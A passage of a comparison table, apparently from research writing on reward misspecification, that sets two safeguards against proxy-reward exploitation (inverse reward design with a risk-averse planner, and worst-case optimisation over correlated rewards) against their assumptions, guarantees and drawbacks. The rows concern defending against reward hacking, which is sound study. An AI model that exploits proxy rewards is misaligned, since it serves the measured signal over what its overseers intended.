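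| Inverse reward design | Features that distinguish new things from familiar ones; a risk-averse planner | No formal bound; the planner tends to avoid unfamiliar things | Avoids harmless novelties too |
| Worst case over correlated rewards | Known correlation r; policy stays where the reference goes | A lower bound on the true gain | Gives up proxy gains that might have been real |
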